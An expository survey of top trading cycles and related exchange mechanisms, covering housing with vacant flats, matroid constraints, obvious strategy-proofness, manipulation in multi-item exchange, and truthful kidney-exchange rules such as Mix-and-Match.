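Housing offices often have vacant flats and applicants who own no flat. In 1999, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez adapted the procedure to this case. The coordinator fixes a priority order of people, then draws an arrow from each person to their favourite remaining flat, from each occupied flat to its owner, and from each vacant flat to the highest-priority person who remains.

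Suppose Ana owns flat 1, flat 2 is vacant, and Ben, a newcomer, has priority over her. If Ana wants flat 2 and Ben wants flat 1, the arrows run from Ana to flat 2, to Ben, to flat 1 and back to Ana, and each gets the flat they want. If Ana prefers to stay, she keeps flat 1 and Ben gets flat 2, whereas under serial dictatorship Ben could take flat 1 from her.

If nobody owns anything, the coordinator can hand out the flats at random and let people trade. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proved in 1998 that this gives every allocation the same probability as serial dictatorship in a random order. When ownership is not random, it can greatly affect who ends up with which flat. Dodda and Shakya (2026) point out in *Inverting Top Trading Cycles* that if everyone ranks the flats the same way, nobody trades, and whoever started with the best flat keeps it.

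Breaking ties between equally liked items by a fixed rule is strategy-proof but not always Pareto efficient. Suppose Ana likes her own flat and Ben's equally, and Ben prefers hers. If the coordinator always breaks ties in favour of a person's own flat, Ana stays where she is, and Ben misses a move that would have left her no worse off. Klaus notes that fixed tie-breaking is efficient when people are indifferent only between identical items, such as rooms of the same type in a dormitory.

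*Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (Kawase, 2026) solves the general problem by postponing the choice between tied items. The procedure also allows limits on who may hold what, such as school quotas. For students who may already have a school place, it works as follows.

1. For each remaining student, the coordinator finds their favourite set of equally liked places that the limits and earlier promises still leave open.
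2. It draws an arrow from the student to the highest-priority remaining student whose current place could be given up to make room for one in that set.
3. When a cycle forms, it promises each member a place from their set, without deciding which.
4. When everyone has a promise, it chooses an assignment that keeps them all.

Suppose Ana and Ben hold the two places at school A, and school B has one vacant place. Ana likes the schools equally, and Ben prefers B. If the coordinator sent Ana to B immediately, Ben would have to stay at A. Instead, it first promises Ana a place at A or B, then promises Ben the place at B, and finally leaves Ana at A.

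Kawase's procedure is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, and no group can make all its members better off by lying. The coordinator can also compute the result efficiently.

The limits at each school must form a *generalised matroid*. To test this, take any two groups of students that the school could accept, and any student who is in only one of them. The school must still be able to accept both groups after this student either moves to the other group or swaps places with someone who is only in the other group. A cap on total intake combined with caps for each district passes the test. A rule that a school must take both of two siblings or neither fails it, because one sibling cannot move from the group with both to the group with neither.

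This condition cannot be weakened. Kenzo Imamura and Kawase proved in 2025 that if one school's limits violate it and there are at least two other schools, each with a single place, then for some starting assignment no rule has all three properties.

### Honesty that participants can recognise

Participants benefit from strategy-proofness only if they recognise it, and several laboratory studies have found that people misreport under top trading cycles. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if the coordinator can run it as a series of questions in which, whenever someone answers, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of a lie. Participants then do not have to consider what others might report.

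Vickrey's auction does not meet this standard when bids are sealed. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 may win nothing, while a bid of 11 may win it at a price of 6. If the price instead rises until only one bidder is left, staying in up to a price of 10 never leads to a loss, and dropping out earlier always gains nothing.

Top trading cycles does not meet this standard with three or more owners. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each like their own flat least. Ana prefers Ben's flat to Cal's, and she is the first of the three to answer a question that reveals which of the other two flats she prefers. If she answers honestly, she may end up with her own flat, because Ben and Cal may want to swap with each other. If she claims to prefer Cal's flat, she may get it, because Cal may want hers. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. The same problem arises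 whoever answers such a question first. By Ma's theorem, no other efficient and individually rational rule can meet the standard when people may have any preferences.

In 2019, Sophie Bade found a rule, the *Crawler*, that meets it when items lie along a line and people like an item less the further it is from their ideal. Suppose the flats are on different floors. People who want to move choose a direction, and neighbours who want each other's flats swap. After each move, they decide whether to stop or carry on in the same direction. If the next flat is better, carrying on is safe, because at worst they keep the one they have. If the next flat is worse, every flat beyond it is worse still, so they should stop.

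Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, tested both rules on 200 students in groups of five. Some students submitted full rankings, and others made their choices step by step. The researchers chose preferences for which all four versions would give the same allocation if everyone was honest.

| Version | Welfare, as a share of the honest outcome | Honest first choices | Honest throughout |
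|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler, step by step | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Top trading cycles, full ranking | 86% | 69% | 66% |
| Crawler, full ranking | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Top trading cycles, step by step | 80% | 52% | 52% |

Only the step-by-step Crawler is obviously strategy-proof, and it produced the most welfare. Top trading cycles did worse when students chose step by step, so asking for one decision at a time is not enough by itself. The evidence is limited. Each version had only two sessions, and the Crawler's lead over top trading cycles with full rankings is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities within sessions.

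Obvious strategy-proofness can also make the outcome less fair. Under top trading cycles, someone whose flat is another person's favourite gets a flat they like at least as much as the one that person started with. *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Liu and Zeng, 2026) considers cases where only two flats are anybody's favourite, after setting aside everyone who would keep their own flat. With four or more people, no efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule always gives the owners of both flats their favourites. Liu and Zeng's rule, *Designator*, guarantees this for at least one of the two owners if preferences follow a line, as they do for the Crawler.

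The coordinator can instead keep top trading cycles and explain it better. Using the proof by Gonczarowski and colleagues, the coordinator can tell each participant that it will carry out all the trades that don't involve them and then give them their favourite of what is left. In a 2024 survey, Thayer Morrill and Roth wrote that this proof might have helped them explain the procedure to school districts. Districts rarely use top trading cycles, and Troyan (2019), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles*, suggests that this may be because participants find it hard to understand. Troyan also shows that a version with priorities is obviously strategy-proof only under a condition that is unlikely to hold in most applications.

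### What the procedure loses by ignoring intensity

Top trading cycles uses only people's rankings, so it cannot account for how much more one person wants an item than another does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal value three flats as follows.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (owns flat 1) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben (owns flat 2) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cal (owns flat 3) | 3 | 50 | 5 |

Ana and Ben swap, Cal stays where he is, and the total value is 17. If Cal got flat 2, Ben flat 1 and Ana flat 3, the total would be 60. If payments were allowed, Cal could pay Ana 10 and Ben 1 to agree. Counting the payments, Ana would end up with 14 instead of 6, Ben with 7 instead of 6, and Cal with 39 instead of 5.

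Without payments, the coordinator cannot rely on what Cal says about how much he wants flat 2. Even if flat 2 were worth 5,000 to him, his ranking and the outcome would not change, and the total would be 17 out of a possible 5,010. The approximation ratio therefore has no upper limit. Blumrosen and Dobzinski's mechanism, which uses payments, keeps the ratio at 8 or below when nobody owns more than one item.

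## Several indivisible items per person

Employees who swap shifts, sports teams that trade players' contracts and collectors who trade cards usually own more than one item. The natural way to extend top trading cycles to them is to treat each item as if it had its own owner. Fujita, Lesca and colleagues (2015) call this *augmented top trading cycles*. The steps are the same as before, except that each person in a cycle gives up only the item that someone in the cycle points to, and stays in the procedure while they have other items to trade.

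A person's ranking of single items does not usually determine which bundles they prefer. It does if they have *lexicographic preferences*, which means they compare the best items in two bundles first, then the second-best if the best are the same, and so on. Someone with these preferences would rather have their favourite item than all the others together, and always prefers having an extra item.

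### Why nobody wants to pay with their better item

Suppose Ana owns a tent and a bicycle, and Ben owns a kayak. Ana ranks the kayak first, the tent second and the bicycle third. Ben ranks the tent first, the bicycle second and the kayak third. If both report their rankings honestly, Ana trades the tent for the kayak and ends up with the kayak and the bicycle.

Ana can do better by claiming to like the tent best. Her arrow then points to her own tent, so she keeps it. Ben's favourite remaining item is her bicycle, so he trades her the kayak for it. Ana ends with the kayak and the tent. Fujita and colleagues use this example to show that the procedure is not strategy-proof.

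No other rule can avoid the problem and still be efficient and individually rational. Any rule with both properties must give Ana the kayak here and give Ben the tent, the bicycle or both.

- Ben could claim to prefer his kayak to the bicycle. An individually rational rule could then no longer give him only the bicycle, and an efficient rule would still have to move the kayak to Ana. He would be sure of getting the tent, so honesty must also get him the tent.
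- Ana could claim to like the tent best. She would then have to keep it, and an efficient rule would have to swap her bicycle for the kayak. Honesty must therefore get her the kayak and the tent.

Only one of them can have the tent. Todo, Sun and Yokoo (2014) proved in *Strategyproof Exchange with Multiple Private Endowments* that efficiency and truthfulness conflict in this way even when all preferences are lexicographic.

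Tayfun Sönmez had proved a more general result in 1999. Under certain conditions on preferences, a rule can be efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof only if everyone is indifferent among the core allocations. This requirement is met when everyone owns one item and has a strict ranking, because the core then contains a single allocation. It is not met in the camping example, where the core contains three allocations and Ana and Ben disagree about which is best. *Two Case Studies for Trading Multiple Indivisible Goods with Indifferences* (Sonoda, Fujita and colleagues, 2014) explains that one of Sönmez's conditions is that nobody regards a different bundle as exactly as good as their own holdings. Under his conditions, no rule has all three properties once even one person owns more than one item.

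Payments would remove this particular obstacle, since the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule also works for bundles, though again it may need a subsidy.

### Hiding, destroying and giving away items

Ana can get the same result without lying about her tastes. If she reports owning only the bicycle, Ben swaps his kayak for it, and she ends up with the kayak and the tent.

Atlamaz and Klaus, in *Manipulation via Endowments in Exchange Markets with Indivisible Goods*, proved that no efficient rule can prevent owners from gaining by hiding items. As with divisible goods, the theorem holds without assuming individual rationality, because owners can always hide everything and keep it. Todo and colleagues treat hiding as a kind of false report, so under their definition strategy-proofness implies individual rationality. A coordinator who cannot check holdings must therefore choose between efficiency and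 truthfulness.

A coordinator who can check holdings can also give up individual rationality. People take turns in a fixed order, each taking as many items as they brought. Coreno (2024), in *Some Characterizations of TTC in Multiple-Object Exchange Problems*, notes that this is efficient and truthful for lexicographic preferences. But it can leave people with items worse than any they brought, and those who expect this will hide their best items if they can.

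Under augmented top trading cycles, a person can benefit even from destroying an item. Suppose four collectors own seven cards. The rankings below omit cards that make no difference.

| | Owns | Ranking, best first | Gets if Ana is honest | Gets if Ana destroys card 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cal | 5, 6 | 1, 7, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 7 | 7, 2 |
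| Dia | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 |

If Ana is honest, she gives card 1 to Cal, Cal gives card 5 to Ben, and Ben gives card 4 to Ana. Dia had wanted card 5, so she swaps her card 7 for Cal's card 6 instead, and Ana misses card 6, her second choice. If Ana destroys card 1, Cal and Dia first swap cards 5 and 7. Ana then trades card 3 for Ben's card 4 and card 2 for Cal's card 6. She ends up with one card fewer than if she had been honest, but if card 6 is worth more to her than cards 2 and 3 together, she gains even if her preferences are not lexicographic.

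Ana could also give card 1 to Eli, an outsider who wants it more than anything else and will keep it. The other trades would be the same as if she had destroyed it, and Eli would gain a card.

Atlamaz and Klaus found that when there are only two owners, destroying items and transferring them are easier to prevent than hiding them. If each owner's ranking of single items stays the same whatever else they have, some efficient and individually rational rules never reward destruction. As with divisible goods, a transfer between the two owners cannot benefit one without hurting the other under any efficient rule. With more owners, there are preferences for which no efficient and individually rational rule prevents profitable transfers.

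Ana can also register under two names. In the camping example, a fictitious cousin could own the tent and claim to like it best, while Ana trades the bicycle for the kayak. Fujita, Lesca and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Complexity Approach for Core-Selecting Exchange under Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences* that under augmented top trading cycles, anything an owner can achieve by hiding items or splitting into several identities, they can also achieve by submitting a false ranking. Ana, for example, could get the same items under her own name by claiming to like the tent best. Checking identities and inventories therefore doesn't protect this procedure from manipulation.

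### Limiting which items can trade for which

The coordinator can restore truthfulness by deciding in advance which trades to allow. Szilvia Pápai's *segmented trading cycles* divide the items into segments so that nobody owns two items in the same segment, and run top trading cycles separately in each. Each segment is then a market with one item per owner, so the guarantees of the previous section apply within it. An owner cannot gain by lying in one segment as long as their ranking of its items does not depend on what they get elsewhere. Hiding an item doesn't help either, because it has the same effect as claiming to like that item best in its segment.

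In the camping example, the coordinator could put the bicycle and the kayak in one segment and the tent in another. Ana and Ben would swap the bicycle for the kayak, and Ana could not gain by lying. But if the tent were the only item Ben preferred to his kayak, nobody would trade, although both would gain from swapping the tent for the kayak. The coordinator has to choose the segments before seeing any rankings, just as it has to choose a fixed exchange rate for divisible goods without knowing people's tastes.

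Pápai proved that these are the only rules that are strategy-proof, satisfy a strong form of individual rationality and meet two further conditions.

Todo and colleagues describe a class of rules in which a directed graph (a set of arrows between items) determines which trades are possible. They found necessary and sufficient conditions on the graph for such a rule to be strategy-proof, including against people hiding items they own.

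Suppose an arrow from one item to another in the graph means that the first item's owner may take the second in exchange, and the coordinator runs top trading cycles along these arrows. Every cycle of trades must then follow a closed route along the arrows. If no closed route passes through two items with the same owner, Ana can never choose between giving up her tent and giving up her bicycle for the same item. The graph splits into separate markets in which each person has at most one item, so the argument for segments applies. Arrows in both directions between the tent and the kayak, and between the bicycle and the kayak, would break this condition, because a route could run from the tent to the kayak, on to the bicycle and back through the kayak. Removing the two arrows between the bicycle and the kayak would restore it.

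### Relying on lies that are hard to find

A coordinator who values efficiency over truthfulness can keep augmented top trading cycles. Under lexicographic preferences, its outcome is always in the core. The argument for single items still works, because no number of lesser items can make up for losing a better one.

Fujita and colleagues defend the procedure on the grounds that finding a profitable lie is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an exchange problem. Each clause of the puzzle lists three statements, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the solver must choose values that make at least one statement in every clause correct. In the exchange problem, Ana owns one item for each statement and wants one item for each clause. She can get a clause's item in exchange for any of its three statement items, but the other owners' preferences prevent her from using contradictory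 statements in different trades. She can get everything she wants only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find the best lie would also solve the puzzle quickly.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Fujita and colleagues acknowledge that a person may often find the best lie anyway. Ana could see without a computer that she should hold back the tent. Ten items can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and someone who knew everyone else's ranking could have a computer try them all. In practice, not knowing the other rankings is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation.

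They also show that no lie can get someone an item they like better than the best item they would get by being honest. Ana gets the kayak whether or not she lies, and card 4 whether or not she destroys card 1. People with lexicographic preferences, who care most about their best item, can therefore gain only lesser items by lying.

The 2018 paper extends the procedure to people whose next choice depends on what they have already received. Someone might want a paddle next if they have received the kayak, and a lantern otherwise. Each person's arrow points to the item they would most like to add to what they have received. The outcome is still in the core, and finding a profitable lie is still NP-hard.

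However, core stability and efficiency depend on these kinds of preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben rank four cards in the same order and value them as follows.

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (owns 1 and 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben (owns 2 and 3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Swapping both pairs would raise Ana's total from 6 to 7 and Ben's from 7 to 9. But no swap of single cards helps both, and augmented top trading cycles leaves everyone with their own cards. Vikram Manjunath and Alexander Westkamp used a case like this to prove that no rule based only on rankings of single items can be both efficient and individually rational for such preferences. Asking for values or rankings of bundles would not make the problem easy, because even deciding whether some reallocation would benefit everyone is NP-complete. The core can also be empty when a bundle's value is the sum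 of its items' values.

### Ruling out only the simplest lies

In a *drop strategy*, a person lies by moving an item they don't own to the bottom of their ranking. Altuntaş and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under lexicographic preferences, no one gains from this lie in augmented top trading cycles. They also proved that no other efficient rule prevents it while matching each item a person brought with a received item that the person likes at least as much.

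Coreno considered an even narrower class of lies, called *truncations*. A person who truncates their ranking picks a cut-off and moves every item they don't own below that point beneath all the items they do own. This amounts to refusing those items. Coreno proved that for lexicographic preferences, augmented top trading cycles is the only rule with these four properties:

- It is efficient.
- Everyone receives as many items as they brought.
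- Nobody receives an item they like less than the worst one they brought.
- Nobody can gain by truncating their ranking.

With one item per person, top trading cycles is the only rule that is efficient, individually rational and resistant to truncation, which strengthens Ma's theorem. A coordinator who wants these properties therefore cannot choose another rule in the hope of a fairer outcome, even if it tolerates every lie except truncation.

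Ana's lie about the tent is neither a drop nor a truncation, because she moves one of her own items above the kayak and leaves the other below it. If she truncated her ranking by refusing the kayak, she would keep the tent and the bicycle. The guarantee is therefore useful only if people try simple refusals and do not think of claiming to be attached to their better items, which seems just as simple.

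A later version of the paper, by Coreno and Feng, shows that resistance to truncation survives when preferences are not lexicographic, as long as swapping one item for a better one always improves a bundle. Resistance to drops does not survive under this condition. Suppose Ana owns cards 1 and 2, and values card 4 at 8, card 2 at 7, card 3 at 6 and card 1 at 1. Ben owns card 3 and wants card 4 most. Cal owns card 4 and wants card 2 most, then card 1. If Ana is honest, she trades card 2 for card 4 and ends with cards worth 9. If she drops card 4 to the bottom of her ranking, she keeps card 2. She then gets card 3 from Ben, Ben gets card 4 from Cal, and Cal gets card 1 from her, which leaves her with cards worth 13.

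Coreno and Feng show that such lies are at least not obvious. The best bundle Ana could get from any profitable lie is no better than the best she could get by being honest, and the worst she could get from the lie is no better than the worst she could get by being honest. She therefore needs some idea of what the others will report to know when a lie would help her.

### Asking only whether a bundle is acceptable

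In all the profitable lies so far, the liar would have received a better bundle by telling the truth, and lied to get one better still. If people care only about whether they get what they came for, such lies gain them nothing. Aziz (2019), in *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences*, assumes that each person has a list of target bundles and is satisfied exactly when the bundle they receive includes one of them.

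For example, Ana owns four cars and wants a painting, but she also wants to keep at least one car. Ben owns the painting and wants either car 1 or a sports bike with a helmet. Cal owns the bike and the helmet and wants car 4. All three are satisfied if Ana gets the painting, Cal gets car 4, and Ben gets the bike and the helmet.

Aziz's *constrained priority* rule finds such allocations as follows.

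1. The coordinator lists every allocation in which each person either gets a target bundle or keeps everything they own. It can impose further limits, such as a maximum number of people in a cycle.
2. It fixes an order of people. If some of these allocations satisfy the first person, it discards the rest.
3. It does the same for the second person with the allocations that remain, and so on down the order.

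A variant first discards every allocation that does not satisfy the largest possible number of people.

Both rules are *weakly consistent*, which means that if the coordinator has fewer allocations to choose from, but one of them satisfies exactly the same people as the original choice, the coordinator must satisfy exactly those people again. Aziz proved that any weakly consistent rule is strategy-proof if it takes nothing from people it leaves unsatisfied.

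Under the priority rule, Ana never needs to lie about her targets or hide any of her holdings to get a target bundle. Suppose she gets one by doing either. The same allocation is possible when she is honest, and the coordinator prefers it to every allocation in which she keeps her holdings. Those allocations are the same whether or not she lies, so if she is honest, the coordinator will still choose an allocation in which she trades. She trades only if she gets a target bundle, so honesty gets her one too.

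The condition that unsatisfied people keep everything is essential, but it can prevent many trades. In an example from Aziz, three people each own three items and want to replace all of them with items they like. They can trade only through one-for-one swaps between two people. Ana and Ben each like two of the other's items and all of Cal's. Cal likes two of Ana's items and two of Ben's.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal own nine items between them. No two of them can satisfy each other without the third, and the three cannot all be satisfied because items are swapped in pairs and nine is odd. If unsatisfied people must keep everything, nobody trades. If they may trade, the coordinator can satisfy any two of the three, but the third can then always become satisfied by lying. For example, suppose Ana is left unsatisfied and one of Ben's items appeals only to her. If she claims not to like it, Ben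 can no longer swap all his items, and the only efficient choice is to satisfy Ana and Cal.

The rules can also be slow to compute. Satisfying as many people as possible is NP-hard even if each person owns only two items.

Sonoda and colleagues found a less extreme restriction on preferences that also allows all three guarantees. Under *top-only preferences*, a person cares only about their best item and how many items they have. For example, someone with three tickets for films showing at the same time will watch the best one and get a fixed refund for each of the others. The procedure gives everyone as many items as they brought. Each person points to their favourite remaining item until they receive one, and after that accepts anything. Lying could therefore help only by getting them a better best item, which the procedure prevents.

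| Option | Guarantees kept | Guarantees lost |
|---|---|---|
| Let people take turns, each taking as many items as they brought | Efficiency; truthfulness about tastes under lexicographic preferences | Individual rationality; truthfulness about holdings |
| Allow trades only within segments, or along a suitable graph | Individual rationality; truthfulness about tastes and holdings | Efficiency |
| Use augmented top trading cycles and rely on profitable lies being hard to find | Efficiency and a core outcome under lexicographic preferences; no lie improves the best item received | Truthfulness |
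| Use the same procedure and aim to exclude only drops and truncations | As above, and neither lie pays under lexicographic preferences | Protection against other lies, such as claiming to like one's own item best |
| Ask only for acceptable bundles and use a priority order | Individual rationality; truthfulness about targets and holdings; efficiency among allocations in which unsatisfied people keep everything | Trades that would satisfy more people at the expense of someone left unsatisfied; any account of which acceptable bundle people prefer |

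## Hospitals that hold back patient-donor pairs

Hospitals that take part in kidney exchange are owners of the kind described in the last section. Each controls several indivisible resources, can hide some and still use them, and in most countries may not accept payment for them.

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type rules it out. Around 40 per cent of living donors are incompatible with the person they want to help, according to Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*. Two or more such patient-donor pairs can exchange donors in a cycle, where each donor gives to the next pair's patient and the last gives to the first. Surgeons usually carry out all the operations in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient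 has received a kidney. Many programmes therefore limit cycles, typically to two or three pairs. An altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return, can start a chain instead.

A larger pool offers more possible exchanges, so programmes try to enrol pairs from many hospitals. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, observed that some hospitals enrolled only their hard-to-match pairs and arranged the easy exchanges themselves. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that could swap with each other. If it enrols both, the coordinator may match one with a pair from another hospital and find no match for the second. The hospital then treats one patient instead of two. The director of one American programme told Ashlagi and Roth that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem".

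Hospitals also hold pairs back because of paperwork and testing costs, which a better matching rule would not change. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that a law could force hospitals to enrol all their pairs, because doctors need discretion over individual cases.

### A line of seven pairs

*Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) studies how many transplants a truthful rule has to give up. It allows only two-way swaps and assumes that each hospital wants as many of its own patients as possible to get a kidney. The coordinator can tell which reported pairs are compatible, so a hospital's only secret is which pairs it has. A hospital can later match its hidden pairs with each other or with its own reported pairs that the coordinator left unmatched.

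In an example that Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver devised in 2007, seven patient-donor pairs form a line, and each can swap only with its neighbours.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |

Seven is odd, so at least one patient goes without a kidney. Whichever hospital that patient belongs to can do better by hiding two pairs.

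- If hospital 1 has a patient left over, it can hide pairs 5 and 6. The coordinator then makes as many swaps as possible by matching pair 1 with pair 2 and pair 3 with pair 4. Hospital 1 swaps pairs 5 and 6 itself, and all four of its patients get a kidney.
- If hospital 2 has a patient left over, it can hide pairs 2 and 3. The coordinator matches pair 4 with pair 5 and pair 6 with pair 7. Hospital 2 swaps pairs 2 and 3 itself, and all three of its patients get a kidney.

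Therefore, no rule that always arranges as many transplants as possible can be truthful. In this example, the lie only shifts the loss to the other hospital, since six patients get a kidney either way. In general, though, the hidden pairs could have made more swaps possible, so the total number of transplants falls. If hospitals could accept money, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule would remove the incentive to hide pairs, as it does for other hidden goods, but someone might have to cover a deficit.

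### How much a truthful rule must lose

The same line shows how far a truthful rule that does not use chance must fall short of the best total. Suppose such a rule leaves out one of hospital 1's patients when everyone is honest. If hospital 1 really had only pairs 1 and 4, the coordinator would see the same thing as if hospital 1 were hiding pairs 5 and 6, so it would have to treat the two situations alike. Two swaps would be possible, but making both would reward hiding, so the rule could make at most one. If the rule instead leaves out one of hospital 2's patients, the same problem arises when hospital 2 really has only pair 7. A truthful rule without chance therefore has an approximation ratio of at least 2.

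A randomized rule may do better. At most six patients get a kidney, so the expected number of transplants is either at most 3.5 for hospital 1 or at most 2.5 for hospital 2.

- Suppose hospital 1 expects at most 3.5. By hiding pairs 5 and 6 it secures two transplants, so the rule can give pairs 1 and 4 at most 1.5 between them on average. Both possible swaps can then go ahead at most three quarters of the time. The expected number of swaps is at most 1.75 out of 2, a ratio of 8/7.
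- Suppose hospital 2 expects at most 2.5. By hiding pairs 2 and 3 it secures two transplants, so the rule can give pair 7 a kidney at most half of the time. The expected number of swaps is at most 1.5 out of 2, which is worse.

Ashlagi and colleagues conclude that no truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 8/7, even if it uses chance. The example supports a slightly higher bound of 6/5. A rule does best here by giving hospital 1 an average of 3⅓ transplants and hospital 2 an average of 2⅔, and each kind of hiding then limits it to 1⅔ swaps out of a possible 2.

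### Mix-and-Match

Ashlagi and colleagues propose a rule called *Mix-and-Match*, which is truthful for any number of hospitals and has a ratio of 2.

1. The coordinator tosses a coin for each hospital to put it on the left side or the right side.
2. It considers only sets of swaps that include as many swaps as possible inside each hospital, and no swaps between hospitals on the same side.
3. Among these, it carries out a set with the most swaps. If several are equally large, it favours hospitals in a fixed order, with those on the left ahead of those on the right.

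A computer can find this set quickly by maximising the total weight of the swaps. Each swap inside a hospital gets a very large weight, each swap between hospitals on opposite sides gets a small weight, and each swap between different hospitals on the same side gets zero.

In the seven-pair line, hospital 2 can make one internal swap, between pairs 2 and 3. Hospital 1 can also make one, between pair 5 and either pair 4 or pair 6. If the hospitals are on opposite sides, the coordinator matches pair 4 with pair 5, so that pair 6 can swap with pair 7. Six patients get a kidney, and only pair 1 is left over. Hospital 1 would do worse by hiding pairs 5 and 6 and swapping them itself. The coordinator would still match pair 2 with pair 3, leaving pairs 1 and 4 with nobody to swap with, so hospital 1 would treat two patients instead of three. If the hospitals are on the same side, only the internal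 swaps take place, and four patients get a kidney.

### Why the hospitals need two sides

With three or more hospitals, maximising internal swaps is not enough to make a rule truthful. Suppose ten pairs form a line. Hospital 1 controls pairs 3 and 8, hospital 3 controls pairs 2 and 9, and hospital 2 controls the other six. The coordinator allows swaps between any hospitals. It maximises internal swaps first, then total swaps, and breaks ties in favour of hospital 1.

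If every hospital reports all its pairs, the coordinator has to match pair 4 with pair 5 and pair 6 with pair 7. It then matches pair 2 with pair 3 and pair 8 with pair 9, because ties go to hospital 1, and this leaves hospital 2's pairs 1 and 10 unmatched. If hospital 2 hides pairs 5 and 6, the coordinator matches 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 7 with 8 and 9 with 10. Hospital 2 then matches its hidden pairs with each other, so all six of its patients get a kidney instead of four.

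We can see how two sides prevent this by comparing the swaps made when hospital 2 is honest with those made when it hides pairs. Together, these swaps link the pairs into paths that alternate between the two kinds. Hiding pairs cannot give hospital 2 more swaps among its own pairs, because the coordinator already arranges as many of those as possible, so any gain must come from swaps with other hospitals.

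A path that leaves hospital 2 through a hiding swap must contain equally many hiding and honest swaps inside each other hospital it visits, because the coordinator maximises that hospital's internal swaps whether or not hospital 2 hides pairs. If the path enters a hospital through a hiding swap, it therefore leaves through an honest one, and vice versa, so the swaps between hospitals also alternate. If every swap between hospitals crosses between the two sides, the path needs an even number of them to return to hospital 2. It therefore returns through an honest swap, and hospital 2 loses as many outside swaps as it gains. In the ten-pair line, the path from pair 4 back to pair 1 passes through hospitals 1 and 3 and uses three swaps between hospitals, so hospital 2 gains at both ends.

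A path that never returns to hospital 2 can still bring it one more patient at each end, for a total of two at most. If the hospital loses an internal swap by hiding pairs, it loses two patients and so gains nothing overall. If it loses no internal swap, it still can't gain, because the coordinator chooses the largest set and breaks ties in a fixed way. A hospital therefore has no reason to lie even if it knows the results of the coin flips.

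### Why the ratio is 2

If the coordinator fixed the sides in advance, two hospitals that could swap only with each other might be on the same side, and the rule would then arrange no swaps. Assigning sides by coin toss puts any two hospitals on opposite sides half the time.

The proof starts with a largest possible set of swaps and changes it until every hospital has as many internal swaps as possible. Each internal swap added removes at most two swaps between hospitals. The coins allow any given swap between hospitals only half of the time, so replacing two of them with one certain swap doesn't lower the expected number of swaps. The expected number is therefore at least the number of internal swaps in the original set plus half the number of swaps between hospitals, which is at least half of the total.

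Mix-and-Match sometimes does no better than this. Suppose four pairs form a line in which only neighbors can swap, and hospital 1 controls the outer two while hospital 2 controls the inner two. Two swaps between the hospitals would help all four pairs, but Mix-and-Match always makes the single swap inside hospital 2, which helps only the inner two.

With only two hospitals, the coordinator can skip the coin tosses and always put them on opposite sides, which also gives a ratio of 2. The seven-pair example shows that no truthful rule without chance can do better. For three or more hospitals, nobody had found a truthful rule without chance that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best total, and Ashlagi and colleagues conjectured that none exists.

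Ioannis Caragiannis, Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Ariel Procaccia found a truthful rule with a ratio of 3/2 for two hospitals. The coordinator counts an internal swap as 1 and a swap between hospitals as 1/2, finds the sets of swaps with the highest total score, and tosses a coin to choose between the largest and the smallest of these sets. In the four-pair line, the internal swap scores 1 and the two outside swaps together score 1, so the rule makes one swap or two with equal probability, an average of 1.5.

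### When honesty costs more than the lies

The worst cases may be rare, so Ashlagi and colleagues also tested Mix-and-Match on simulated patients. They drew blood types and tissue compatibility from realistic distributions and gave every hospital the same number of pairs. For each combination of hospital number and size, they generated 400 pools and ran the rule 200 times on each, assigning hospitals to sides at random each time. They compared the results with the best possible outcome and with the outcome when every hospital first matches as many of its own pairs as it can and enrols only the rest. Each row below divides 200 pairs among a different number of hospitals.

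| | Patients matched at best | Under Mix-and-Match | If hospitals hold back | Pools in which a given hospital gains by holding back, if the coordinator maximises transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hospitals of 100 pairs | 91.4 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 72% |
| 4 hospitals of 50 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 73% |
| 10 hospitals of 20 | 91.3 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 51% |
| 20 hospitals of 10 | 91.1 | 74.8 | 84.5 | 27% |

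With two hospitals, the truthful rule recovers more than half of the transplants that would be lost if hospitals held back pairs. (The figure of 89.0 must come from always putting the two hospitals on opposite sides. Assigning sides by coin toss would allow only internal swaps half of the time and give a lower figure.) With ten hospitals, about 15 patients miss out on a transplant under the rule, twice as many as when hospitals hold back pairs (about 7.5). The rule does worse because it bans swaps between hospitals on the same side, which rules out about half of the swaps between hospitals. Ashlagi and colleagues concede that it may be hard to persuade hospitals that refusing such swaps is best for their patients.

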